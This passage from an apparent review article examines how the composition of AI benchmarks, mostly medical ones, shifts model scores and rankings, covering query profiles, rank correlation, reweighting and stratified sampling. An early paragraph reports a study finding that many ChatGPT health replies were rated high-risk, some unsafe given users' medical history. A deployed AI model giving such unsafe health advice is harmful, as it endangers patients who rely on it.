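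The results by type of work are more consistent. All ten models scored lower on treatment (median 53.0) than on diagnosis (median 59.1). A test weighted towards diagnosis, such as MedQA, would therefore tend to overstate how well these models handle questions like those in Real-POCQi, where treatment was the most common theme. Eight of the ten also scored lower on treatment in PhysicianBench, which tests work with electronic health records. However, its diagnosis scores are all multiples of one-seventh, so they appear to be based on only seven cases.

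Roy Chowdhury and Garimella studied the safety of ChatGPT's replies in real conversations. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated each reply from 1 (most dangerous) to 7, and a conversation counted as high-risk if its worst reply scored 3 or less. Between 33% and 48% of conversations about symptoms or managing a condition were high-risk, compared with 8–12% of those seeking general information. Benchmarks have plenty of questions about symptoms but few about managing a condition, so high risk occurs in a well-covered category as well as a neglected one. The contrast suggests that a benchmark with too many general-information questions would make a chatbot look safer than it is.

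These ratings come from a model judge rather than a clinician. One author read 400 conversations and found a specific fault in all 128 that the judge had rated high-risk, but this check could not show how many dangerous replies the judge had missed. Rating each conversation by its worst reply also makes long conversations more likely to count as high-risk, which could explain part of the difference if people discuss symptoms at greater length. Many of the replies came from older versions of ChatGPT.

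Roy Chowdhury and Garimella then gave the judge a summary of what each user had disclosed in earlier conversations. The share of high-risk conversations rose by 13 to 17 percentage points, and the judge now rated about a quarter of the seemingly safe conversations unsafe for the person asking. Fitness conversations went from among the safest to among the riskiest, because exercise or fasting that suits a healthy adult can harm someone with an ulcer or an eating disorder. In Rajkomar and colleagues' data, by contrast, a fixed rule labels every Fitbit prompt low-risk. A benchmark can have the right share of fitness questions and still miss this danger if its questions leave out the user's medical history.

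The evidence is weakest for older patients. InclusionMed's task labels do not include age, and Roy Chowdhury and Garimella had few older users. It is still unclear whether models give worse advice to people over 65, who often take several medicines at once.

### Publishing a query profile

Medical journals expect reports of clinical trials to describe who took part, following guidelines known as CONSORT. A trial that enrolled only people under 60 does not have to prove that its drug works differently in older patients, but readers can see that it did not include any. Rajkomar and colleagues propose the same rule for health benchmarks. Each would come with a query profile that reports five things:

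1. The balance of medical topics.
2. The mix of intents, such as education or chronic care.
3. How much context the queries provide.
4. How urgent and risky the situations are.
5. How many queries include lab results, vital signs or scans.

They have released software that produces such a profile automatically. The proposal takes builders little effort and does not require anyone to agree on the right mix. A diabetes clinic could check how many of a benchmark's queries concern diabetes before deciding whether the score is relevant.

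The five headings could be improved by explicitly including the patient's age and region. The 16-field version has both, and the paper's first criticism of existing benchmarks concerns them. A profile should also count queries that state no age separately from those about adults. Trials rarely have missing ages because researchers can ask participants.

Separate totals can also hide missing or rare combinations. The six benchmarks include 1,508 longer conversations and 73 queries about suicidal thoughts, but only four queries are in both groups. A reader who saw only the two totals could easily assume a larger overlap. Publishing the labels for every query, as Rajkomar and colleagues did for their data, lets readers count the combinations they care about.

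A profile describes the benchmark's mix of queries but not what the mix should be. To help decide that, a hospital could run the same software, which accepts any set of queries in a standard format, on a sample of its own patients' questions. It could then compare the two profiles category by category, without relying on national visit statistics or another company's chatbot logs.

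## Does the mix of questions change which model comes out ahead?

A benchmark that underrepresents chronic care can still show which model is best for a clinic, as long as the models rank in the same order on chronic care as on everything else. Researchers can check this without rerunning the models by changing which stored answers count, or how much each counts, and comparing the new ranking with the old one.

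### Comparing two rankings

Most of these experiments use Kendall's tau (τ), a rank correlation based on pairs of models. A pair agrees if the same model is ahead in both rankings, and is reversed if not:

τ = (agreeing pairs − reversed pairs) ÷ all pairs

Suppose a benchmark ranks three models X, Y, Z, while a hospital's own mix of questions ranks them X, Z, Y.

| Pair | Ahead on the benchmark | Ahead on the hospital's mix | Result |
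|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y | X | X | Agrees |
| X and Z | X | X | Agrees |
| Y and Z | Y | Z | Reversed |

Here τ is (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33. Identical rankings give 1, opposite rankings give −1, and unrelated ones give about 0. Without ties, the share of reversed pairs is (1 − τ)/2, so a τ of 0.90 means 5% of pairs changed order.

The same single swap among 12 models would leave τ at 0.97, because it would reverse only one of the 66 pairs. Tau also gives a swap at the top the same weight as one at the bottom, although buyers care far more about the top. *RankShift* (2026), a study of document-parsing systems, also reports top-*k* churn, the share of the best *k* models that drop out of the top *k* when the test changes.

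### Scores move, but the overall order mostly holds

*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025), revised in 2026, presents BenchHub, a collection of 54 existing benchmarks with about 839,000 questions in ten languages. A fine-tuned language model labels each question by subject, by the skill it requires and by whether it concerns a particular culture. In validation, 87% of the subject labels were correct.

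The researchers ran 15 open-weight models on about 33,000 English and 21,500 Korean questions. They then drew 100 test sets of 1,000 questions in each of four ways: at random, stratified by subject, matched to the subject shares of MixEval, and matched to those of Chatbot Arena, another general benchmark. More than half of MixEval's questions are about the humanities and social sciences, compared with about a quarter of Chatbot Arena's.

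On average, a model's highest and lowest scores across the four mixes were 3.39 points apart in English and 4.95 in Korean. (The published table of English scores gives a slightly larger average, about 3.7.) The order of the models changed much less. Between any two mixes, at most 6 of the 105 pairs of models changed order on the average English scores, so τ was about 0.88 or higher. The models' scores mostly rose and fell together. For example, all 15 models scored higher with Chatbot Arena's mix than with the stratified one.

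Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues (2026) tried the same thing in medicine with *AcuityBench*, which tests whether models can judge how urgently someone needs care, on four levels from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department. The benchmark pools cases from five sources, including HealthBench and posts to a medical forum on Reddit. The researchers scored 12 models on the 527 cases with a single correct answer, then recalculated the ranking leaving out one source at a time, and once with equal weight for each level of urgency.

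| Change | Cases removed | τ | Pairs reversed, out of 66 | Largest change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the Reddit posts | 180 | 0.758 | 8 | 5 places |
| Equal weight for each urgency level | 0 | 0.818 | 6 | 3 places |
| Drop HealthBench | 250 | 0.848 | 5 | 3 places |
| Drop any one of the three smaller sources | 19–44 | 0.970 | 1 | 1 place |

Claude Opus 4.7 stayed first and Llama 3.3 70B stayed last throughout, but dropping a source moved individual scores by up to 13.5 points. Judging by the results for each source, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed most, falling from 63.0% to about 49.5% without HealthBench. Three-quarters of the HealthBench cases are emergencies, which most of the models recognise fairly well.

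GPT-5-mini fell from third to eighth when the Reddit posts were dropped, because five other models rose past it while its own score stayed close to 78%. It had also scored 78% on the Reddit posts, but many other models did poorly on them. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, got only 54% right.

The two papers draw nearly opposite conclusions from similar results. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* calls composition a "hidden variable in model comparison", while Linzmayer and colleagues see the ranking as broadly stable, although absolute scores and some middle places change. The evidence favours stability in the overall order. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* reports a statistically significant shift in a model's rank in just over half of its comparisons between mixes. But with 100 simulated test sets per mix, even a shift of a fraction of a place can be significant.

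Rankings are stable partly because models good at one kind of question tend to be good at others. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) points out that standard item response models assume the more able language model is more likely to answer any given question correctly. If that were exactly true, no mix of questions could reverse the true order of two models.

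*BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) measured how close real scores come to this ideal, using results for 4,576 open models from version 2 of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which averages six general benchmarks. Its measure, effective dimensionality, is 1 if a single pattern explains all the differences between models, and 6 if six unrelated patterns contribute equally. The result was 1.7. Two of the benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and a reasoning test called BBH, ranked the models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.96.

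Wide gaps between models' scores also keep a ranking stable. *Whose Gold?* (2026), which tested whether changing the human annotators changes a ranking, warns that a τ of 1 may only mean that no two models were close enough to swap places. Scores on AcuityBench ranged from 53% to 85%, so part of its ranking's stability comes from comparing strong models with weak ones.

### First place is less secure

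When Sha and Zhao removed MMLU-Pro from the leaderboard, the new ranking had a τ of 0.946 with the old one. Although this τ is high, roughly 280,000 of the about 10.5 million pairs among the 4,576 models changed order. The leader dropped to fourth, but nine of the top ten models stayed in the top ten. When they kept only three benchmarks, chosen to overlap as little as possible, τ fell to 0.837 and half of the top ten changed.

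They also gave the six benchmarks 10,000 sets of random weights. When every combination of weights was equally likely, the leader changed in 38% of trials, and 23 models came first at least once. The leader changed in 12% of trials when the weights stayed close to equal, and in 63% when one or two benchmarks could count for nearly everything. The 38% figure therefore depends on how far someone thinks the weights could reasonably vary. It also counts every change of leader equally, whether the new leader is ahead by ten points or a tenth of a point.

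In the BenchHub experiment, the leader changed under only one of the four English mixes and none of the Korean ones. Claude Opus 4.7 stayed first on AcuityBench under every change of source, but removing the Reddit posts would shrink its lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro from 6 points to about half a point. The answer format mattered more. When the models replied to the same cases in conversation and a judge model inferred the urgency they conveyed, Gemini 2.5 Flash came first and Claude Opus 4.7 sixth.

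Some models rank first by luck even when the mix of questions stays the same. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, repeatedly resampled the tasks in 14 benchmarks and ranked the models again each time. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, two of 173 entries tied for first with 79.2%. They estimate that luck raised the leading score by 0.9 points and that the top 13 entries are too close to separate reliably. On 12 of the 14 benchmarks, several models were similarly hard to separate at the top. To show that the mix of questions affects which model leads, an experiment therefore has to find more changes of leader than chance alone would produce.

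### Near-tied models

*Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* builds on differential item functioning (DIF), a concept from human testing, and includes a control for chance. A question shows DIF if people of equal ability from two groups have different chances of answering it correctly. For instance, an arithmetic problem about cricket scores may be easier for pupils who follow cricket. Translation can have a similar effect on models. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) found that, on average, 31.8% of translated MMLU questions showed significant DIF relative to their English versions.

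In the near-tie study, the groups are five families of open models: Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi. The researchers used stored answers to five general benchmarks and proceeded as follows:

1. They divided the accounts that had uploaded the models into two halves, so that no account's models helped to choose the questions used to score them.
2. In one half, they estimated each model's abilities from its whole pattern of answers, ignoring its family.
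3. For each question, they estimated how much better or worse each family did than those abilities predicted. The gap between the most and least favoured families is the question's DIF.
4. Within each subject and band of difficulty, they kept the half of the questions with the least DIF. They weighted these so that every subject and band counted as much as before.
5. They scored the models in the other half on the selected questions, then swapped the halves and repeated the process.
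6. They counted reversals among pairs of models from different families whose scores on the full benchmark were within one point of each other.

Discarding half the questions in any benchmark will reverse the order of some nearly tied models by chance. To measure this effect, the researchers drew 1,000 random subsets with the same number of questions from every subject and difficulty band, and weighted them in the same way.

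| Benchmark | τ with the full benchmark | Near-tied pairs | Reversed on low-DIF questions | Reversed on random questions (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.924 | 308 | 47.1% | 18.5% |
| BBH | 0.915 | 2,226 | 42.1% | 25.2% |
| MMLU | 0.930 | 3,235 | 40.7% | 16.3% |
| HellaSwag | 0.948 | 4,533 | 30.9% | 11.4% |
| WinoGrande | 0.900 | 5,574 | 33.8% | 34.7% |

On the first four benchmarks, choosing low-DIF questions reversed far more near ties than choosing questions at random did. The rate for MMLU-Pro was close to the 50% expected from tossing a coin for each pair. Choosing low-DIF questions had no extra effect on WinoGrande, but only because a random half of the questions already reversed a third of the near ties.

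Models are somewhat less likely to switch order when the gap between their scores is larger. Among all MMLU-Pro model pairs within five points of each other, including the closest ones, 23.6% switched order on the low-DIF questions and 4.5% on random questions.

The weights kept each subject's share fixed, so these reversals came from the choice of questions within each subject and difficulty band, which is an example of within-category error. Even with perfectly balanced subjects, either of two closely matched models could come out ahead.

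The responsible questions are also hard to recognise by reading them. When two language models compared 250 high-DIF questions with matched ones on ten features, such as whether a question involved space or time, the comparison showed no reliable difference.

The size of the effect is uncertain. With a second method of estimating ability, the excess of reversals over chance fell from 24.4 to 9.2 points on MMLU and from 16.9 to 7.5 on BBH, though it remained significant on all four benchmarks. Near-tied models from the same family also reversed about ten points more often than chance, so differences between families explain only part of the result. No family gained consistently, and the researchers do not present the low-DIF questions as a fairer test. The reversal rates come from a systematic choice of questions, and the ordinary choices of benchmark builders may reverse fewer near ties.

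### Choosing a model for one use

The four BenchHub mixes all cover many subjects, but a specialised user may care about only one. When the researchers ranked models on single subjects, 29.5% of model pairs switched order between the "Science" and "Art and Sports" rankings (a τ of about 0.41). For example, Qwen3-14B beat Llama 3 70B by 79.0% to 72.4% in science but lost by 45.8% to 54.1% in art and sports. These two subjects probably contrast more sharply than most, but they show that an average over many subjects can hide large differences in ranking.

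*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* also builds test sets for particular uses, such as an English legal chatbot. The top model on the chatbot test set differs from the top model on the stratified general mix. The table below also shows results for law questions alone.

| Questions | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General mix, stratified by subject | 69.3% | **70.4%** | 63.8% |
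| Legal chatbot profile | **70.7%** | 69.8% | 60.7% |
| Law questions only | 63.8% | 66.8% | **67.7%** |

Each row has a different winner. The legal chatbot profile is the average of three equally weighted scores: one for law questions, one for reasoning questions on any subject, and one for questions that need a free-form answer. Qwen3-30B-A3B wins on this profile by only 0.9 points, mainly because it scored 74.4% on reasoning, against 68.2% for Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B. A law firm that wants accurate answers about the law might reasonably prefer either of the other two models. The choice of model therefore depends on the intended use, and equally on how someone turns that use into a mix of questions.

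Few studies check a benchmark's mix of questions against real outcomes. *RehearsalBench* (2026), which tests whether models can predict the effects of changes at a company, compared its ranking of 12 models with their accuracy on real changes. The benchmark put 89% of pairs of models in the right order. The same five models led both rankings, although the benchmark's second-placed model came fifth on real changes. The LMArena text leaderboard, which ranks models by the preferences of the general public, put 60% of pairs in the right order, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

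The rank correlation between *RehearsalBench* and the real changes was 0.92, though the 95% interval was wide (0.50 to 0.92). This suggests that a benchmark designed for the task is a much better guide than a popular general one such as LMArena. But LMArena also judges answers differently, so the mix of questions may explain only part of the gap. LMArena's own rankings also vary between types of request, and *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) found particularly sharp differences in data processing and mathematics.

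### Do the findings extend to the strongest models?

The BenchHub, *BenchScope* and near-tie experiments used only open-weight models, many of them small or derived from one another. AcuityBench included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, which were leading models when Linzmayer and colleagues tested them in April 2026, but their developers have since released stronger ones. The exact reversal rates therefore may not apply to the best current models.

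The mix may matter more among the strongest models. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, effective dimensionality fell to 1.4 among fairly strong models but rose again to about 2.5 among the strongest, so the strongest models differed in more ways than those just below them. Sha and Zhao suggest that the strongest models' developers had trained them with different priorities, such as reasoning or following instructions.

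The choice of models can change the sign of a correlation. Across all 4,576 models, scores on MATH, a mathematics benchmark, and MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, had a correlation of about +0.5. In a subset of 188 models that over-represents well-known ones, it was −0.64. Sha and Zhao prove that if two benchmarks have a correlation of ρ, no positively weighted average of their scores can have a correlation above √((1 + ρ)/2) with both. For the 188 models, that limit is 0.42, so any overall score that averages the two this way would be a poor guide to at least one of the two abilities.

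*Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026) repeatedly drew a random half of its 899 questions, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview stayed first in 94% of the draws. The average τ among the top ten models was 0.89. However, each draw kept the disciplines in the same proportions, so the test measured the effect of chance in choosing questions, not the effect of changing the mix. Even with the mix fixed, gaps of less than about two points were too small to be reliable.

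InclusionMed's results by specialty give more direct evidence about recent models. Kimi K3 did much worse in psychiatry than in internal medicine, while psychiatry was the stronger of the two for GPT-6 Astra. Moving a tenth of the weight from internal medicine to psychiatry would therefore lower Kimi K3's overall score by 2.6 points and slightly raise GPT-6 Astra's.

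## How can a skewed set of questions be corrected?

Benchmark builders can plan the mix of questions before collecting any, or correct for a skewed mix afterwards by recalculating the score from the results in each category. Planning gives a more precise score for the same number of questions. Recalculating takes almost no effort and works on existing benchmarks.

### Planning the sample

The planned version is called stratified sampling, and it has five steps:

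1. Divide the target domain into categories, so that every possible question belongs to exactly one.
2. Set the target mix.
3. Decide how many questions each category needs.
4. Draw that number at random from the part of the sampling frame that belongs to the category.
5. Record how many questions each category had in the frame and how many were drawn.

A category's share of the questions can differ from its share of the score. In the earlier example of a medical advice line, 3% of calls were emergencies, which gave nine emergency questions out of 300. The builders could instead draw 100 calls about minor ailments, 100 about chronic illnesses and 100 about emergencies from a clinic log of 100,000 calls. For a model that gets 60% of emergencies right, this would reduce the standard error of the emergency result from 16 percentage points to 5.

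Emergencies now make up a third of the questions, so the plain average no longer reflects how the model does on the usual mix of calls. Weighting each question by the recorded number of calls it represents corrects this. Each minor-ailment question represents 700 calls, each chronic-illness question 270 and each emergency question 30. If the model gets 95% of the minor-ailment questions right, 80% of the chronic-illness questions and 60% of the emergency questions, its plain average is 78.3%, but its weighted average is 89.9%.

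These sampling weights are routine in health surveys. *Weighting*, a guide from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention to a national health survey, defines a person's basic weight as 1 divided by the probability of selecting that person. The survey deliberately recruits extra people from some groups. In 2015–2016, non-Hispanic Black people made up 21.4% of the sample but 11.9% after weighting. Weighting also lowered the estimated share of adults with high blood pressure from 35.9% to 32.1%.

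An oversampled category cannot be combined with the rest without recorded selection probabilities. *From a Word-Level Dictionary to Sentence-Level Semantics* (2026), a study of software that detects grievances in text, labels some sentences drawn at random and others chosen by a keyword score. The paper warns that a pooled score over an arbitrary mixture of the chosen sentences "estimates no well-defined quantity".

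American regulators already require medical software that marks suspicious areas on scans to be tested on enough cases from each important group, such as patients with a relevant second disease. According to FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), there must be enough cases to estimate performance and its margin of error for each group.

*CoEval* (2026), a system that generates benchmarks for custom tasks, guarantees the same minimum number of questions for every combination of attributes and publishes the actual counts. With 1,000 questions and 40 combinations, the minimum would be 25, which would give a standard error of about 10 percentage points for each combination. But the system generates its questions instead of drawing them from a log, so the counts are not evidence that the questions are typical of what people ask.

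### Reweighting existing results

To reweight a finished benchmark, an analyst multiplies the score in each category by the category's target share and adds up the results. This gives the same score as a weighted average over all the questions, where each question's weight is its category's target share divided by the category's share of the benchmark.

| | Questions | Target share | Weight per question | Model A | Model B |
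|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronic care | 50 | 45% | 4.5 | 60% | 75% |
| Preventive care | 50 | 25% | 2.5 | 70% | 75% |
| Acute care | 400 | 30% | 0.375 | 90% | 80% |

Reweighting lowers model A's score from 85.0% to 71.5%, the true figure if the questions are typical. But the score becomes less precise. With *p* for a category's target share, *s* for the model's score in it and *n* for its number of questions, the standard error is

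√(Σ *p*²*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*)

Model A's standard error is 3.5 points, up from 1.6 before reweighting. More than three-quarters of the variance comes from the 50 chronic-care questions, which now count for 45% of the score. Doubling the number of chronic-care questions would reduce the error to 2.8 points, while doubling the 400 acute questions would leave it at 3.5.

The statistician Leslie Kish gave a quick way to measure this loss in 1965. If *w* is the weight of each question, the effective sample size is

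(Σ*w*)² ÷ Σ*w*²

Kish's effective sample size here is 500² ÷ 1,381, or about 181, so the reweighted score is roughly as precise as one from 181 questions drawn in the right proportions. A score from a new sample of 500 questions in the target proportions would have a standard error of about 1.9 points. Kish's formula uses only the weights, so it doesn't account for the fact that a model's results may vary more in some categories than in others. Hait (2026), in *Target-Aware Sequential Inference*, therefore treats Kish's figure as a useful check on data already collected, not as a way to design a new sample.

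Kish's formula also shows how well one set of questions can serve readers who want different mixes. The next table gives the effective sample size of two sets of 300 questions for the advice line. The frequency mix is 70% minor ailments, 27% chronic illness and 3% emergencies. The safety officer's mix, which is based on stakes, is 20%, 30% and 50% in the same order.

| Questions (minor, chronic, emergency) | Frequency mix | Mix by stakes |
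|---|---|---|
| 210, 81, 9 | 300 | 34 |
| 100, 100, 100 | 177 | 263 |

The proportional set is best for the mix it was built to match and nearly useless for the other. The equal set works reasonably well for both, which is a good reason to oversample small categories when a benchmark will have many kinds of users.

In practice the loss is often modest. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) reweights test questions to compare models' calibration, or how well their confidence matches their accuracy. It calculated Kish's figure for 120 comparisons and found a median effective size of 90% of the actual size, though in one case it was only 14%. The hospital group's 36% would have been among the lowest. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) recommends also reporting the largest share of the total weight carried by any one case, because a single answer could decide the result.

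### Comparing models on the same questions

After reweighting, model B leads model A by 76.5% to 71.5%. Treating the two scores as independent gives this lead a standard error of 4.8 points, so it could easily be chance. That calculation overstates the uncertainty, because both models answered the same questions. If the 50 chronic-care questions happen to be easy ones, both scores rise and the gap between them changes little. The variance of the gap is

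Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B)

The covariance, Cov(A, B), is positive when the models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. Miller recommends a paired comparison, which uses this covariance to reduce the variance, by a third in one example. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) also recommends paired comparisons generally.

To combine pairing with reweighting, the analyst takes the difference between the two models on each question, averages the differences within each category and applies the target shares. If the models' results were correlated at 0.5 within every category, the standard error of B's lead would fall from 4.8 to 3.4 points. The lead would still be only 1.5 standard errors, compared with 2.6 for a fresh proportional sample of 500 questions. Reweighting is therefore enough to discredit A's six-point lead on the original benchmark, but the hospital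 group would need more chronic-care questions to establish that B is better.

### Untypical questions and wrong combinations

Reweighting removes only the mix error. The within-category error changes from Σ*q*(*b* − *a*) to Σ*p*(*b* − *a*), which can be larger. In the earlier example, a 5-point error on the chronic-care questions added half a point to model A's benchmark score, but it would add 2.25 points to its reweighted score.

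Reweighting can even make a score less accurate. In the earlier example with unusually hard acute cases, the two errors cancelled out, so A's benchmark score of 71.4% was almost exactly correct. Reweighting removes only one of the errors, and the score falls to 66.4%.

Dividing categories more finely can help if the analyst knows what share each smaller category should have. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) rewrote benchmark questions in different writing styles. The rewriting failed more often at some difficulty levels than at others, so the surviving set could contain too many easy questions. The researchers grouped the questions by the models' average score and restored each group's original share. They could do this because they had the complete original set. A hospital has no record of how difficult its everyday questions are for models, so it would have to test models on a random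 sample of them.

*Importance Sampling is All You Need* (2025) gives each question its own weight, based on how probable its text is in the old benchmark and in the new one whose scores it aims to predict. This avoids fixed categories, but questions with similar texts can still differ in difficulty.

Reweighting by a single characteristic, such as age, can also fail to correct unrealistic combinations of characteristics, which scenario grids are designed to prevent. Suppose 400 of 1,000 real patients are over 65 and 300 are overdue for a test, including 200 of the over-65s. A set of 1,000 artificial patients could match both totals even if all 300 overdue patients were under 65. Reweighting by age would change nothing, because the age shares already match.

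Bazgir, Nasir and colleagues (2026) at Oracle Health examine how to make artificial patient records more realistic in *Improving the Realism of Synthetic Clinical Benchmarks Under Utility Constraints*. They studied a benchmark for AI agents that look for gaps in care, such as an overdue blood test. Its patients came from Synthea, a program that generates medical histories, and staff then acted out clinical work with these fictional patients in demonstration software.

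Only 12.75% of the entries in the resulting records had enough information to tell whether a patient had received the care in question, and 38.9% of patients had no such entry. The benchmark still passed the company's automatic checks of whether it was usable, as did a deliberately unrealistic version in which the team filled in many missing fields but left the formulaic descriptions unchanged.

Bazgir and colleagues also made two more careful revisions with fixed rules. These raised the share of usable entries to 20.1% and reduced the share of patients with no usable entries to 3.1%. The team then compared the records with summary figures from real ones, where 30.5% of patients had no usable entries. On this measure, the original benchmark was much closer to the real records than the revisions. The average difference from the real records across all compared features rose from 9.7 to 30.7.

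Bazgir and colleagues treat internal realism and closeness to real records as separate goals. Closeness seems more important for a benchmark that is supposed to represent real patients, and a fuller record is not necessarily more realistic. The real records were messier than the artificial ones, with the patient's race unknown in 65% of cases and language in 64%.

Bazgir and colleagues suggest checking whether records are realistic within groups as well as overall. A benchmark builder would check, for example, the ages of patients with usable entries, and the share of overdue tests in each demographic group. The team has not yet shown that benchmarks that pass these checks give more accurate scores.

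### Categories with no questions

If a category has no questions, there is no result to reweight. The analyst can still work out how far the missing category could move the score. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, sets out the general method for missing data, which economists call partial identification. If *m* is the missing share of the target and *s* is the score on the rest, correctly weighted, then

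(1 − *m*)*s* ≤ true score ≤ (1 − *m*)*s* + *m*

Suppose a benchmark has no questions on prevention, which accounts for 23% of visits to doctors' offices in the United States, and a model scores 85% on everything else. If categories are weighted by their share of visits, the model's true score lies between 65.5%, if it would get every prevention question wrong, and 88.5%, if it would get every one right. The range is 23 points wide, the same as the missing share. Sampling noise adds further uncertainty, and more questions in the other categories would reduce only that noise.

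Analysts often drop the missing category and rescale the other weights to add up to 100%. This gives a single figure, 85%, but assumes that the model would also score 85% on prevention. Manski argues that such assumptions are rarely credible outside well-run experiments. A weaker assumption can still narrow the range of possible scores. If the hospital group is confident that the model would get at least half the prevention questions right, the range shrinks to 77.0–88.5%.

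One objection is that the ranges are too wide to be useful. Manski reports that the statistician William Cochran, who had helped propose similar worst-case calculations for surveys in 1954, made the same objection to them in 1977. The objection has some force for comparisons between models, because a model would need a lead of about 30 points on the other 77% to stay ahead overall whatever the results on prevention.

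A wide range does, however, show the builder where new questions would be most valuable. A random sample of thirty typical prevention questions would measure the model's accuracy in that category with a standard error of at most about 9 points. Because the category has a weight of 0.23, this would add only about 2 points to the standard error of the overall score. Ordinary sampling noise would thus replace most of the 23-point range.

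### Using fewer questions

New questions are expensive when experts have to write or grade them, so several recent papers study how to spend a budget most efficiently. The classic answer, from the statistician Jerzy Neyman in 1934, is to give each category questions in proportion to its target share multiplied by the standard deviation of its results. A category in which a model gets nearly everything right needs few questions, because another one would barely improve the estimate.

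Neyman's rule can give a standard error only slightly lower than that of a proportional sample. For model A, it would divide 500 questions into 259 on chronic care, 135 on preventive care and 106 on acute care, which would lower the standard error from 1.94 points to 1.90. The best allocation also differs between models and depends on results that nobody has yet.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, use a smaller, cheaper model to guess where the results will vary:

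1. The small model answers every question in the pool ten times.
2. The software measures how much the ten answers differ in meaning. Questions with no variation form one group, and the rest form four groups of equal size.
3. It gives more of the budget to large groups and to groups with less agreement.
4. It draws questions at random within each group, experts provide the correct answers, and each group's result counts according to its size in the pool.

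On four benchmarks, this method needed 15–28% fewer expert-labelled questions than simple random sampling to reach the same precision, and 22.9% fewer on average. On MMLU-Redux, a cleaned-up version of MMLU, 144 questions gave the same precision as 200 chosen by simple random sampling.

Grouping the questions accounted for only part of the benefit. On MMLU-Redux, sampling each group in proportion to its size gave a mean squared error 91% of that for simple random sampling, while the variance-based allocation gave 84%. Small differences between these figures may be due to chance, because in one test the method beat the version that used the true variances, which should be the best possible.

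Liu and colleagues prove that their estimate is unbiased, but only for the pool of questions they started with. If 80% of the pool concerns acute care, the method will efficiently estimate a score that is skewed towards acute care. An evaluator who wants a different mix also has to weight each topic by its target share.

*Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes* (2026) applies stratified sampling to grading. A language model grades every document, and people check a sample to correct its mistakes. Choosing that sample by category instead of at random can make the final estimate more precise. For instance, the sample can include more of the documents that are probably hard for the model to grade.

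Hait considers evaluators who keep testing until one model is clearly ahead. Using stored results for 15 models on MMLU, Hait simulated a comparison between the top two and required a valid margin of error for each of the 57 subjects throughout testing. When the target mix weighted each subject by its number of questions, sampling the subjects equally took a median of 33,085 paired tests. Sampling them in the target proportions took 25,485, or 23% fewer.

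These numbers are high mainly because each subject has its own guarantee. In a separate simulation with four categories, dropping the separate guarantees reduced the median number of tests from about 4,500 to about 1,000. An evaluator who needs only one overall comparison should therefore not require 57 separate guarantees. Stopping early also requires special margins of error. When Hait simulated two equally good models and checked an ordinary 95% interval after every batch, the procedure rated a given model as better 16% of the time, instead of the 2.5% expected from a single check.

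### Choosing and reporting the target mix

All these methods require someone to choose a target mix of questions. When a hospital is buying a model for its own use, its managers can use a log to find how often each kind of question comes up and ask clinicians how much is at stake in each. A public benchmark has many kinds of users, who may want different mixes. *A Theoretical Framework for Adaptive Utility-Weighted Benchmarking* (2026) proposes averaging the weights that each group of stakeholders wants, giving some groups more influence if necessary. It applies this to performance measures, but the same arithmetic works for categories of questions.

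An average can hide a disagreement that matters. Suppose a patients' group and an emergency department choose different mixes for the hospital group's benchmark, and the builders give each equal influence:

| Who sets the mix | Chronic, preventive, acute | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients' group | 60%, 30%, 10% | 66.0% | 75.5% |
| Emergency department | 10%, 10%, 80% | 85.0% | 79.0% |
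| Average of the two | 35%, 20%, 45% | 75.5% | 77.3% |

Model B scores better on the averaged mix, but the emergency department would be better off with A. Publishing the first two rows would help both groups more than publishing the third.

*EmbodiedGovBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that control robots, recommends reporting the ranking under at least three sets of weights and flagging any reversals. *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026) gives two mathematics tests 70% of the weight in its main score, but also reports results with equal weights and other weightings. In *BankerToolBench* (2026), which tests investment-banking work, GPT-5.4 stayed first under every set of weights tried, but those weights applied to the grading criteria, so a different mix of banking tasks could still change the leader.

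The builders should fix the main target mix before they see any results. Otherwise, in the hospital example, anyone who wanted model A to win could choose a mix with 60% acute care and defend it as reasonable. The builders can also report results for other mixes, as long as they label them as alternatives.

Readers can also apply their own weights, much as BenchHub lets users assemble their own mix of questions. To do this, they need the number of questions and each model's score in every category, but a query profile gives only the number of questions. Results for each question are more useful than category scores because they let readers regroup the questions and make paired comparisons between models.

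## How is a benchmark kept current when a field's knowledge changes?

A benchmark with a fixed set of questions becomes less representative as its field changes, even if the original mix was right. The correct answer to a question can change, a topic can fall out of practice, or a new topic can appear that no question covers.

*Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (Huang, Quan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a changed answer. A patient has a 3.5-centimetre lung tumour that has spread to several groups of lymph nodes in the middle of the chest. Until the end of 2024, the American staging manual classed this as stage IIIA, for which surgery was an option after initial treatment. Since January 2025, the manual has classed it as stage IIIB, which doctors commonly treat with combined chemotherapy and radiotherapy instead of surgery. A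 question with "IIIA" in its answer key is now stale, meaning that its stored answer is no longer correct.

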